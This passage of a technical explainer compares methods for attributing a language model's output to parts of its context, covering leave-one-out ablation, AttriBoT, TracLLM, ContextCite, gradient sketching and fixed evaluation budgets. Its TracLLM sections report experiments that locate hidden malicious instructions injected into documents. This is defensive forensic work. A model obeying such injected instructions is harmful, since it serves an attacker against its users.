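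The method can also fail when a paragraph's score exactly equals the sum of its sentences' scores. Suppose one sentence strongly supports the model's answer and another sentence in the same paragraph supports a rival answer just as strongly. Removing the paragraph removes both effects, so its score is near zero and the method drops both sentences from the analysis.

Even for the sentences that are kept, the final scores measure their effect in the shortened context, not the original one. A sentence can matter more in the shortened context because other text that supported the answer has been removed.

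### Scoring with a smaller model

The analyst can compute the leave-one-out scores with a smaller model, called a proxy. If a model with 70 billion parameters wrote the response, for example, the proxy could be a model with 8 billion parameters that is given the same context and response. The proxy doesn't have to be able to write the response itself, as long as removing the same units lowers the response's probability under both models.

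On HotpotQA sentences, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 3.1 70B, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.88. Both proxies came from the same model family as the target, with the same architecture and kind of training. Accuracy fell somewhat when Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy instead.

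A proxy is presumably least reliable when the two models have learned different facts or differ in ability. If only the large model learned a fact in training, the small model will depend more on the passage that states it. If an answer requires combining two passages and only the large model can do this, removing either passage may have little effect on the small model's probabilities.

Proxies need only the text of the response, so an open model could also be used to compute leave-one-out scores when a commercial model's log-probabilities are unavailable. The proxy would usually come from a different family, however, so the weaker results for mismatched models would apply.

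AttriBoT can also use the proxy only to choose which units the large model scores. In this method, called proxy model pruning, the proxy scores every unit, AttriBoT keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the large model scores those again in a context that contains only those units. This corrects the proxy's mistakes about the units it ranked highly, but it can't recover a unit that the proxy ranked too low. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten units that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, these included 85% of the units that were important to the 70-billion-parameter model.

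The table gives the theoretical speed-up of each method over plain leave-one-out, where the target model has P parameters and the proxy has P′. The example has 160 passages, a 70-billion-parameter target and an 8-billion-parameter proxy.

| Method | Speed-up | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value caching | 2 | 2 |
| Hierarchical attribution, with H units per group and a fraction β of groups kept | H(n − 1) / ((β²H + 1)n − βH − H) | 6.3 (groups of 8, a fifth kept) |
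| Proxy model | P / P′ | 8.75 |
| Proxy model pruning, with a fraction α of units kept | P(n − 1) / ((α²P + P′)n − αP − P′) | 8.5 (10 passages kept) |

If the number of groups kept stays fixed while the input grows, the hierarchical speed-up approaches H and the speed-up from pruning approaches P/P′. With pruning, the second scoring by the large model therefore adds almost nothing to the total computation for long inputs.

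### What the combined speed-up costs in accuracy

Caching works with any of the other methods, and hierarchical attribution can use a proxy in place of the target. Liu and colleagues note that the speed-ups then multiply. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter proxy gives a factor of 70, keeping three of every ten paragraphs in a typical HotpotQA context gives about 3.3, and caching gives the measured 1.6. The product is about 370, consistent with their reported speed-up of more than 300. At that speed, scoring the context takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model took to generate the response.

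They evaluated AttriBoT on three sets of questions about supplied text:

| Dataset | Context | Examples | Units per example | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Part of one Wikipedia article | 1,000 | 50 sentences | 1,592 |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles | 1,000 | 41 sentences | 1,249 |
| QASPER | A research paper on language processing | 998 | 38 paragraphs | 4,116 |

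The experiments used SQuAD articles cut to ten paragraphs and only QASPER papers with fewer than 60 paragraphs, so that it stayed practical to compute exact leave-one-out scores as a reference. The accuracy results therefore come from fairly short inputs, although the savings matter most for long ones.

To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues first computed the exact scores and identified the important units with a statistical test for outliers. The test checks whether the highest score is too far from the average to be ordinary variation, sets it aside and repeats the check on the rest. They then ranked all the units by their approximate scores and calculated the average precision of the ranking. For each important unit, this measure takes the fraction of units ranked at or above it that are important, and averages these fractions. If a context has two important units and the approximate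 method ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The measure ignores the sizes of the scores and the order of the unimportant units, so a method can do well on it and still give inaccurate scores.

They compared AttriBoT with four other methods:

- total attention weight, which adds up the attention that a unit's tokens receive over all heads and layers;
- gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in the unit's token embeddings;
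- similarity between the embeddings of the unit and the response;
- ContextCite, which removes random halves of the context and fits a linear surrogate model to the results.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, some version of AttriBoT was at least as accurate as each alternative while using no more compute, on all three datasets. It matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. This comparison somewhat favors AttriBoT, because accuracy was judged against leave-one-out scores, while ContextCite measures a unit's average effect when about half of the other units are missing too.

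The results for Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly the same, except that total attention weight scored about 10 points higher than it had with Llama, and AttriBoT no longer beat it when using comparable compute. Liu and colleagues call this baseline's performance surprisingly good but do not explain it. Attention weights may therefore be a reasonable low-compute substitute for some models, but the Llama results show that they are not for every model.

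The loss in accuracy is harder to determine than the speed-up. The only figure they give is a 10% drop in mean average precision on HotpotQA at a speed-up of 300, measured against the sentences that human annotators marked as important. This figure measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They also report that their shortcuts preserve agreement with the annotators better than agreement with the target model's own scores, so the loss in faithfulness is probably larger than 10%.

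They recommend always caching, then using hierarchical attribution or pruning, keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences. They recommend proxies only if the analyst needs more speed. For text without paragraphs, they suggest groups of about ten sentences.

### Searching for the few units that matter

Someone investigating an attack may only want the few passages responsible for an output, and has no use for a score for every passage. The search in TracLLM by Wang and colleagues is designed for this. The user chooses K, the number of units to report, and the search proceeds as follows:

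1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, and so on until there are more than K groups.
2. Score every group.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single unit.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with 8 groups of 25. It keeps 5, splits them into 10 groups of 12 or 13, keeps 5 of those, and so on until it reaches single passages in the sixth round. In total it scores at most 58 groups.

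The search works with any scoring method, including leave-one-out, but Wang and colleagues designed it mainly to make Shapley values practical to compute. The usual way to estimate these values is to put the units in a random order, add them to an empty context one at a time, and record how much each addition raises the probability of the response. A unit's estimate is its average increase over e random orders. Applying this method directly to n units takes O(en) evaluations, meaning the number grows in proportion to e times n. TracLLM's search takes O(Ke log n), because each round involves at most 2K groups and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. With 20 random orders, the 200 passages would take 4,000 evaluations directly and at most 1,160 with the search.

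The evaluations also get shorter, because the discarded groups are no longer in the input and the remaining text roughly halves in each round. The total number of tokens processed is therefore proportional to Ken instead of en². On a synthetic context of 40,000 words, direct Shapley sampling cost 18 times as much as TracLLM, though this figure comes from a single example. On real documents containing hidden malicious instructions, the two methods had similar precision, which here is the fraction of reported passages that really contained injected text:

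| Dataset | Shapley time | TracLLM time | Shapley precision | TracLLM precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1,876 seconds | 404 seconds | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA | 4,280 seconds | 645 seconds | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 1,703 seconds | 359 seconds | 0.98 | 0.98 |

TracLLM is still slower than plain leave-one-out, which took 192 seconds on MuSiQue. However, leave-one-out rarely found the malicious passages, because each document contained the instruction five times. TracLLM is slower partly because it runs three scoring methods by default (Shapley, leave-one-out and scoring each group on its own) and keeps the highest score. It also averages only the largest 20% of the increases recorded for each group, on the grounds that many random orders are uninformative. These changes can improve detection, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values.

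Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible unit if three conditions hold. First, the model produces the output either only when all the responsible units are present or whenever at least one of them is. Second, the group scores are exact Shapley values for whether the model gives that output. Third, K is at least the number of responsible units. Groups that contain a responsible unit then have positive scores, and all other groups score exactly zero. At most K groups can have positive scores, so the search keeps all of them in every round.

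In practice the scores are estimates, and real outputs often depend on the context in more complicated ways. The search can wrongly discard a group because of sampling noise, or because the group contains both text that makes the output more likely and text that makes it less likely. It never reconsiders a discarded group. If K is too small, the analyst can remove the units found so far and search again for as long as the output stays the same. With ten malicious instructions in each document and K = 5, this took 2.1 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages.

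Another search method, from *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), treats the task as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns from each result. It chooses which combination of segments to test next based on earlier results, so it uses fewer evaluations on segments that already look irrelevant. It needed up to 30% fewer evaluations than existing methods for attributions of similar or better quality. It relies on a linear model of the segments' effects, so it should also have trouble when the combined effect of several segments is not the sum of their separate effects. A predictor trained on earlier ablations needs no new ones, and the one built by Cohen-Wang and colleagues takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

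### Estimating every score from a few gradients

Liaw and colleagues prove that if the model satisfies a condition called stability, one can estimate all n leave-one-out scores, with a guaranteed accuracy, from a number of evaluations that doesn't depend on n.

The method removes a unit gradually by giving it a variable w, which runs from 0, where the unit is fully present, to 1, where it is gone. The method multiplies the unit's share in every attention average by 1 − w before the model rescales the shares to sum to one. Setting w to 1 is the same as blocking attention to the unit everywhere. Ordinary ablation only uses w = 0 and w = 1, but because w is continuous, the output measure also has a slope at w = 0, which is how fast it changes as w starts to increase.

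Slopes are useful because a model can compute all of them at once. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope for every unit with a small multiple of the computation in one forward pass, however many units there are. If the output measure changed in a straight line as each dial turned, the slopes would be the scores and a single call would be enough.

Attention does not behave that way. As a simplified illustration, suppose the output measure is the share of attention that one unit receives. The table compares a unit that starts with 10% of the attention with one that starts with 90%. The remaining columns show how far the measure falls when w goes from 0 to 1, the fall predicted from the slope alone, and the fall predicted when further corrections for curvature are added.

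| Initial share | Actual fall | Slope alone | Slope and 1 correction | Slope and 3 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.171 | 0.310 |

The slopes are identical, although one unit matters nine times as much as the other. When a unit dominates, turning its dial down slightly barely changes its share, because the rescaling makes up for most of the loss. The share drops sharply only when the dial is almost all the way down. A gradient method can therefore greatly underestimate the most important unit in the context.

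The corrections are the higher-order terms of a Taylor series, which describes a curve by its slope, its curvature, the change in its curvature, and so on. For the 10% unit, each term is a tenth of the one before, so two or three are enough, but the ratio is nine-tenths for the 90% unit, so a good estimate needs dozens.

### What stability means

Roughly, a model is stable on an input if these corrections shrink quickly. With many units, the second-order terms include one for each unit's curvature and one for each pair of units. The pair term measures how much turning one dial changes the effect of the other. The third-order terms cover triples, and so on. To measure the total size of the terms of order r, Liaw and colleagues take the square root of the sum of their squares. The theorem requires this total to be at most α/4ʳ, where α is a constant, so the limit falls by a factor of four with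 each order.

The stability condition comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which addresses the related problem of predicting how a model would behave if some examples had been missing from its training data. Earlier methods usually assumed additivity, meaning that the effect of removing several examples is the sum of their separate effects. Gunn objects that this assumption introduces an error that more computation cannot reduce. Stability allows examples to interact, as long as the more complicated interactions are small, and more computation can then make the error as small as desired.

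For text, the condition is demanding because it limits the total over all units. If every sentence interacts a little with its neighbors, the total grows with the square root of the number of sentences. The constant α then grows too, and the permitted error grows in proportion to α. The claim that the number of evaluations doesn't depend on length holds only if α stays about the same as the text gets longer.

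### How the sketching algorithm works

Calculating every interaction would take far more work than ablation. To avoid this, Liaw and colleagues use sketches, which are random summaries of the interactions:

1. Compute the output measure and all the slopes for the full input.
2. Choose a random number for each unit, and calculate how all the slopes would change if every dial turned at once, each in proportion to its random number.
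3. For each unit, multiply the change in its slope by its own random number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random numbers, discard the most extreme results for each unit, and average the rest.
5. Use the same results to estimate which units have the noisiest averages, and ablate those units in the ordinary way.

The change in a unit's slope mixes the unit's own curvature with its interactions with other units. Step 3 separates the two. After the multiplication, each interaction term contains a product of two independent random numbers, which averages to zero over many repetitions, leaving the unit's own curvature. The random numbers have to be complex numbers because the corresponding cancellation at higher orders fails for real ones.

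For an error proportional to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations. Stability keeps this number low by limiting the total interaction, so only about 1/ε units can have very noisy estimates. Step 5 handles those directly, and the remaining units need only about 1/ε sketches, apart from logarithmic factors. A direct adaptation of Gunn's method, which sketches the output measure rather than its slopes, would need about log(n)/ε².

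Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat √(log(1/ε))/ε by more than a constant factor if it can only request values, slopes and changes in slopes of this kind. They construct a case with random interactions between pairs, in which each request reveals too little about the individual curvatures. Their proof does not rule out a faster algorithm that examines the model's internal computation directly.

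With the constants used in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure require about 19,500 evaluations, which is more than it would take to ablate every token of the 16,000-token input in the worked example. For an ε of 0.01, the number is about 114,000. Proofs often use larger constants than an algorithm needs, but the guarantee itself saves evaluations only on inputs with a very large number of units.

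Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary evaluation, because it requires backpropagation and carries a short polynomial through the network in place of every number. If the algorithm uses N orders of the series, the computation per sketch grows in proportion to N log N and the memory in proportion to N. The analyst also needs access to the model's gradients and attention, which rules out models available only through a text interface.

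### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on the twelve news items described earlier. They ran 128 trials with 8 sketches each and used up to four orders of the series. The total size of the terms fell from each order to the next, as stability requires. With the same number of sketches, their estimates varied less between trials than those from the adaptation of Gunn's method. The algorithm's estimate of its own noise was accurate enough to be useful, since it stayed above the real variation and rose with it for the items they examined.

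All of this applies only to the eleven irrelevant items. The item about the coating had the largest slope, so they ablated it directly and kept it in the prompt for the sketches. The algorithm allows this, but the test therefore measured the decay of the terms only for items whose removal has little effect. Items with the same slope can also have very different effects, as in the attention example, so choosing which items to ablate by slope could miss an important one. Step 5 of the full algorithm chooses them by estimated noise instead.

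A single prompt with twelve units can't show whether the total interaction stays bounded in a context with thousands of units, where the method would save the most work. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and note that, with only twelve units, ablating each one may well be faster.

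## What is lost when the number of evaluations is capped?

Analysts often set a cap, which is a fixed limit that keeps the cost of ablation within a budget. What they give up depends on what they limit:

| What the analyst limits | What gets worse |
|---|---|
| How many units get a score | Coverage: an important unit may never be tested |
| How many units the text is divided into | Resolution: each score describes a longer stretch of text |
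| How many random ablations go into an estimate | Precision: the scores contain more random error |
| How many examples a study includes | Confidence: the average over examples is less certain |

Suppose a document has 2,000 sentences and the model's answer depends on exactly one of them. Removing that sentence makes the answer very unlikely. Leave-one-out would take 2,000 evaluations (counts in this example exclude the one for the unaltered document). If the document has 50,000 tokens, those evaluations would take the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example about 5.4 hours on one A100. But the analyst has time for only 64, which would take about ten minutes.

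### Scoring only some of the sentences

If the analyst scores 64 of the 2,000 sentences, chosen at random, the chance that the decisive one is among them is 3.2%. This chance grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, so a 50% chance requires 1,000.

The other 96.8% of the time, all 64 scores are about zero. The analyst would see the same scores if the model had ignored the document and answered from its training, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that it did. Results should list the other 1,936 sentences as untested instead of giving them scores of zero.

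A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average score. But when one sentence has all the influence, the estimate is of little use for a single document, because it is usually zero and occasionally 31 times too high.

The analyst can do better by choosing which sentences to score, for example with a smaller proxy model or a search formula. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) tested one such formula, BM25, which ranks text by the words it shares with the question. The test used 3,279 questions about documents in which people had marked the relevant text. The typical document had only 36 units. BM25 ranked a marked unit first for 39% of the questions, compared to 10% for a random order. Its top five units included 55% of the marked ones on average, so scoring only those five would have missed nearly half of the marked evidence. BM25 could also miss text that influences the model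 but shares few words with the question, such as a hidden instruction.

### Merging sentences into blocks

The analyst could instead divide the document into 64 blocks of 31 or 32 sentences and remove one block at a time. Every sentence is then removed once, and the block that contains the decisive sentence stands out. But the analyst has used all 64 evaluations and still doesn't know which sentence in that block mattered. Removing the block's sentences one at a time would bring the total to about 96 evaluations.

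A first round of 64 blocks uses more evaluations than necessary. With two rounds, the total is lowest, at about 90 evaluations, when the text is split into about 45 blocks of 45 sentences. A third round reduces the total to 38. The analyst removes 13 blocks of about 154 sentences one at a time, repeats this with the highest-scoring block divided into 13 smaller blocks of about 12, and then tests single sentences.

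The extreme version of this is repeated halving. The analyst removes each half of the document in turn, picks the half whose removal made the answer unlikely, splits it, and repeats the process. Getting from 2,000 sentences to one takes 11 rounds of two evaluations each, or 22 evaluations in total.

| Procedure | Evaluations | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 64 random sentences | 64 | 1 | Finds the sentence 3.2% of the time |
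| Remove 64 blocks | 64 | 1 | Narrows it down to 31 or 32 sentences |
| Remove 64 blocks, then search the best one | About 96 | 2 | Finds the sentence |
| Remove 13 blocks, then 13, then 12 sentences | 38 | 3 | Finds the sentence |
| Halve repeatedly | 22 | 11 | Finds the sentence |

Searches with more rounds are harder to run in parallel, because each round depends on the result of the one before. With 64 GPUs, an analyst could finish the first procedure in the time of one evaluation, but halving would take at least 11 times as long. The early rounds also remove so much text at once that, in a real document, removing the wrong half may have the larger effect, and the search then fails.

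### The 64-unit limit in Jevidence

Cheng and colleagues used merging to limit the number of leave-one-out evaluations in a study of classifiers built from language models. These classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Jevidence learns to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights, so the study needed real scores for training and comparison. Even with the limit, scoring the 3,279 test questions took about 120,000 evaluations per model.

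Their units are mostly sentences, table rows and headings. When a document has more than 64 units, the procedure joins the two neighbors with the shortest combined length and repeats this until 64 remain. No text is lost. They chose the limit before seeing any results on the test questions. It affected 689 questions, or 21%, and almost all of these came from three datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Questions with merged units | Marked units that are mostly other text |
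|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI (contracts) | 206 | 105 (51%) | 10.8% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports) | 527 | 203 (39%) | 2.1% |
| ConditionalQA (government guidance) | 445 | 336 (76%) | 9.2% |
| The other four | 2,101 | 45 (2%) | 0.3% or less |

The last column shows one sign of lost resolution. A unit counts as marked if it overlaps the human annotation by at least half the length of the shorter of the two, so a long merged unit can count as marked because it contains one short annotated phrase. In ContractNLI, about one in nine marked units is mostly unannotated text.

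Cheng and colleagues reran Jevidence and several competing methods without merging, and the gap between them stayed within 1 to 2%. They also compared Jevidence's results on questions with and without merged units. The share of questions with a marked unit in first place was about 1% lower with merging, and the share of marked units in the top five was about 3 to 5% lower. This comparison can't isolate the effect of merging, because the merged questions also have longer documents and come mostly from different datasets.

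The limit therefore seems to have done little harm in this study, but the merging was mild. In the three most affected datasets, the median unit had only 19 to 24 words after merging. Reducing 2,000 sentences of that length to 64 blocks would produce units of about 600 words, and these results provide little evidence about merging on that scale.

### Removing random halves of the text

Another approach is to remove many sentences in every evaluation and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the main method of this kind for language models. It works as follows:

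1. For each sentence, flip a coin to decide whether to keep it, and delete the others.
2. Compute the probability p of the model's original response given the remaining text.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new coin flips until the budget runs out.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the values from step 3 from which sentences were present.

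The surrogate model gives each sentence a weight, which is its score, and predicts the output by adding up the weights of the sentences that are present. Because so much other text is missing, these scores can differ from leave-one-out scores even with no cap on the number of evaluations.

ContextCite's software uses 64 ablations by default, according to Wang and colleagues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 in their experiments. One example used 32 ablations of a 98-sentence text about Antarctic weather. Two sentences were responsible for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each, so the surrogate predicted the model's behavior well.

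### Why 64 ablations can be enough for 2,000 sentences

In general, 64 measurements are not enough to determine 2,000 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the measurements perfectly. ContextCite therefore relies on sparsity, which means that only a few sentences have any real effect.

In the example, the answer stays likely in every ablation that keeps the decisive sentence and becomes unlikely in every ablation that removes it. An irrelevant sentence has a one-half chance of fitting this pattern in each ablation, so each ablation rules out about half of the irrelevant sentences that remain. After 11 ablations, about one irrelevant sentence still fits by luck. After 22, the chance that any of them fits is about 1 in 2,000. A document twice as long needs only about one more ablation.

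Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that when k of d sentences are relevant, the number of ablations needed is O(k log d), so it grows in proportion to k times the logarithm of d. Going from 100 sentences to 2,000 multiplies the logarithm by only 1.65. The theorem applies because the coin flips are independent and fair, so sentences don't tend to appear and disappear together.

ContextCite finds sparse weights with a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights wᵢ and a constant b to minimize

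average of (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where yⱼ is the converted probability in ablation j, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not. The first part is the prediction error. The second part is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and it makes most of them exactly zero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Real measurements are noisier than the example, because removing a thousand other sentences also changes the output a little. With 64 ablations, the highest correlation with the output among 1,999 irrelevant sentences would typically be about 0.41 by chance. As a rule of thumb, the decisive sentence needs a clearly higher correlation than that, which means explaining well over 17% of the variation (0.41 squared). With 256 ablations, the highest chance correlation is only about 0.21, or 4% of the variation. A small number of ablations is therefore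 enough to find dominant sentences reliably, but not to distinguish moderately important ones from noise.

Sparsity also depends on the task and the unit of text removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were relevant to any one statement in news summaries or in answers about Wikipedia articles. When they removed words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of new ablations less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words interact too strongly for a linear model. Their contexts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences depending on the dataset, and the longest had 872, so the 2,000-sentence document is more than twice as long as any they tested.

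The analyst can check whether the budget was large enough by leaving some ablations out of the fit and comparing the surrogate's predictions for them with the actual results. If the predictions are poor, either there were too few ablations or the effects don't add up the way a linear model assumes.

### When a fixed budget costs more than leave-one-out

Using a fixed number of random ablations takes fewer evaluations than leave-one-out only if the text has more units than there are ablations. Cheng and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 ablations, which makes 129 evaluations including the unaltered input. Their median document had 36 units, for which leave-one-out needs only 37 evaluations.

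| Units in the document | Leave-one-out evaluations | ContextCite evaluations with 128 ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 37 | 129 |
| 64 | 65 | 129 |
| 128 | 129 | 129 |
| 2,000 | 2,001 | 129 |

Because of the 64-unit limit, their test set has no document on which ContextCite needed fewer evaluations than leave-one-out.

Counting evaluations makes random ablation look slower than it is, because each altered input has only about half of the text. On MuSiQue, Wang and colleagues measured 192 seconds for leave-one-out, or about 1.7 seconds per evaluation, and 411 seconds for ContextCite with 500 ablations, or about 0.8 seconds per evaluation.

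If each random ablation takes half as long as a leave-one-out ablation, 128 of them take as long as leave-one-out on about 64 units. Key-value caching mainly speeds up leave-one-out, so it raises the break-even point to about 100 units. For the 2,000-sentence document, random ablation is far faster with or without caching.

### If the decisive sentence appears twice

Now suppose the document contains a second copy of the decisive sentence, and either copy is enough for the model to give its answer. Removing one copy doesn't change the answer, so scoring sentences one at a time misses both, even with all 2,000 evaluations.

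Removing 64 blocks one at a time works only if both copies are in the same block, which happens about 1.5% of the time if their positions are random. Even then, the search inside the block fails because it removes one sentence at a time, leaving the other copy in place. Halving fails in the first round if the copies are in different halves, which happens about half the time. Otherwise, it fails in whichever later round separates them.

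A different version of halving does survive. In each round, the analyst gives the model only one half of the remaining text, then only the other half, and permanently discards one half if the other is enough to keep the answer likely. A second copy elsewhere does no harm, because each test now shows whether a piece of text is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. This finds one copy in 22 evaluations. The analyst can then delete that copy from the original document and search again, finding both copies in 44 evaluations. This version has its own weakness, because it fails if the answer requires two different sentences that end up in different halves. (The Shapley values in TracLLM's search can detect text that matters only in combination.)

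Random ablation usually survives a second copy too. Both copies are missing in a quarter of the ablations, and only then does the answer become unlikely. Each copy gets about half of the score that a single copy would have had. Further copies make the task much harder:

| Copies of the sentence | Ablations that remove every copy | Correlation between each copy and the output, without noise |
|---|---|---|
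| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.18 |

With 64 ablations of a 2,000-sentence input, the highest score an irrelevant sentence gets by chance is about 0.41. Two copies of a relevant sentence would usually stand out above that, but three often would not.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with hidden instructions allow a rough check of this calculation, since each document contained the same instruction five times. About 16 of 500 random ablations would remove all five copies, compared with only two of 64. ContextCite with 500 ablations had a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, 0.78 on NarrativeQA and 0.90 on QMSum, while leave-one-out had a precision between 0.17 and 0.21. Random ablation was therefore much more precise than single removals when there were five copies, but it needed far more ablations than ContextCite's default.

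### Limits built into software

Software often sets a limit that the user never chose, and similar-looking settings can mean very different amounts of work. In Captum's ShapleyValueSampling class, n_samples defaults to 25. This is the number of random orders in which Captum adds the units, and each order takes one evaluation per unit. The 2,000-sentence document would therefore take 50,000 evaluations, 25 times as many as leave-one-out. At the default setting, a budget of 64 evaluations would be enough for only two units.

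Reducing n_samples to 1 cuts the number of evaluations to that of leave-one-out. In the example, one order is enough to find the decisive sentence, because the answer becomes likely as soon as that sentence is added. If the sentence appears twice, the copy added first gets all the credit, so the analyst finds one copy, whereas leave-one-out would find neither. More orders help divide credit fairly and average out noise.

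Captum also has a ShapleyValues class, which tries every possible order of the units. For n units, this takes n × n! evaluations, or 4,320 for six units and 35,280 for seven. The documentation recommends it only for fewer than about seven units. It also notes that the same values could be computed with 2ⁿ evaluations, or 64 for six units, but that Captum does not yet do this.

Some defaults limit how many units can get a nonzero score, rather than the number of evaluations. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate to random ablations. When Cheng and colleagues ran it with 32 ablations, the SHAP library's default selection step kept at most 10 units and gave the rest a score of exactly zero. In a document with 36 units, at least 26 would therefore score zero, and those zeros can't be read as measurements of no effect.

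The choice of ablations matters as well as their number. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to ablations that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With 2,000 units, the ablations that remove exactly one unit have 500 times the total weight of those that remove exactly half. Yet removing one unit gives information about only that unit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP's weighting with ContextCite's equal weighting for fitting the surrogate and found that equal weighting identified more influential sentences, especially with few ablations.

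LIME, an older method that ContextCite builds on, gives more weight to ablations that leave most of the text in place. In the version that Cheng and colleagues ran, an ablation that removed half of the units had a weight of about 0.5, and one that removed 90% had a weight of 0.02. LIME's text sampler removes anywhere from one unit to all of them, so many ablations get little weight. Their 32 ablations carried about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones.

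### Studying only some examples

Researchers also save evaluations by testing a method on fewer examples. Wang and colleagues, for example, used only the first 100 documents in each of their long-document datasets. If a method succeeds on a fraction p of n randomly chosen examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Examples | Margin if half succeed | Margin if 90% succeed |
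|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 3,279 | ±1.7 points | ±1.0 points |

Precision averages fractions instead of counting successes, but those fractions also lie between 0 and 1, so the margin for 100 documents is still at most about 9.8 points.

The main differences that Wang and colleagues report are much larger than this margin. On MuSiQue, leave-one-out had a precision of 0.17 and TracLLM had 0.94. In a test with three copies of the malicious instruction, the attack succeeded 77% of the time before they removed the five passages that TracLLM identified and 3% of the time afterwards. But TracLLM and Shapley values with 20 random orders differed by at most three points, too little to show which is more accurate. Both methods ran on the same documents, so a document-by-document comparison might detect a smaller difference. The formula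 assumes a random sample, and the first 100 documents in a dataset may not represent the rest.

The experiment that compared the accuracy of TracLLM, Shapley values and ContextCite at different amounts of computation used only ten documents. For a sample of ten, the same formula gives a margin of error of up to 31 points, and the formula is unreliable for so few examples. The experiment can reveal a large difference between methods, but it can't rank methods that perform similarly.

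The test of how runtime grows with length used one document and one output. A single example would be useless for measuring accuracy, but it is less of a problem for runtime, which depends mostly on the number of evaluations and the length of each input. These vary little between documents of the same size.

Some test sets are small because examples are hard to produce, rather than because evaluations are limited. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find planted instructions, one of their test sets had 20 examples because writing the attacks by hand was laborious. Another had 22 because only about 2% of 1,000 automated attacks succeeded. In sets of this size, one failure changes the success rate by about five percentage points.

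When the total number of evaluations is fixed, studying more documents leaves fewer evaluations for each. With 6,400 evaluations, an analyst could run leave-one-out on three documents of 2,000 sentences or use 64 evaluations on each of 100 such documents. For estimating an average over many documents, the second option is usually better with random ablation, because much of the random error in the individual scores averages out. Using more documents doesn't help an analyst who scores 64 random sentences in each one and reports the highest score, because about 97 of the 100 samples would not include the decisive sentence.

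## What does removing one part at a time miss?

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time and leaves all the others in the input. Its scores can therefore mislead when units repeat or depend on each other, even if the analyst has enough compute to run every evaluation. Two new versions of the museum example show how.

In the first version, one sentence says that the museum stays open until nine on Fridays, and a timetable further down gives the same closing time. Either passage is enough for the model to answer "nine". In the second version, one passage says that the museum stays open until nine on market day, and another says that market day is Friday, so the model needs both. In each version, the two passages are labelled A and B, and the output measure is 1 if the model answers "nine" and 0 if it doesn't.

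| Passages in the input | Either is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out score of passage A is the value with both passages minus the value with only passage B. If either passage is enough, this is 1 − 1 = 0, and B also scores 0, even though removing both passages removes the answer. If the answer requires both, each passage scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores then add up to 2, twice the effect of removing the two passages together.

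Shapley values average each passage's credit over the orders in which the passages could be added, and two passages have only two orders. If either passage is enough on its own, the first one added gets all the credit. If both are necessary, the second one does. Each passage is first in one order and second in the other, so each scores 1/2 in both cases.

Random half removal measures A's average effect when B has a 50% chance of being present. This average is called the Banzhaf value, and the weights in ContextCite's surrogate model estimate something close to it. A matters only when B is absent if either passage is enough, and only when B is present if the model needs both. Each happens half the time, so A again scores 1/2 in both cases.

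| Method | Score of each passage if either is enough | Score of each passage if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random half removal | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values and random half removal therefore identify both passages in both cases, but they give the same scores in each case. An analyst who sees two scores of 1/2 can't tell whether deleting one passage would change the answer, which leave-one-out does show.

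### More than two passages

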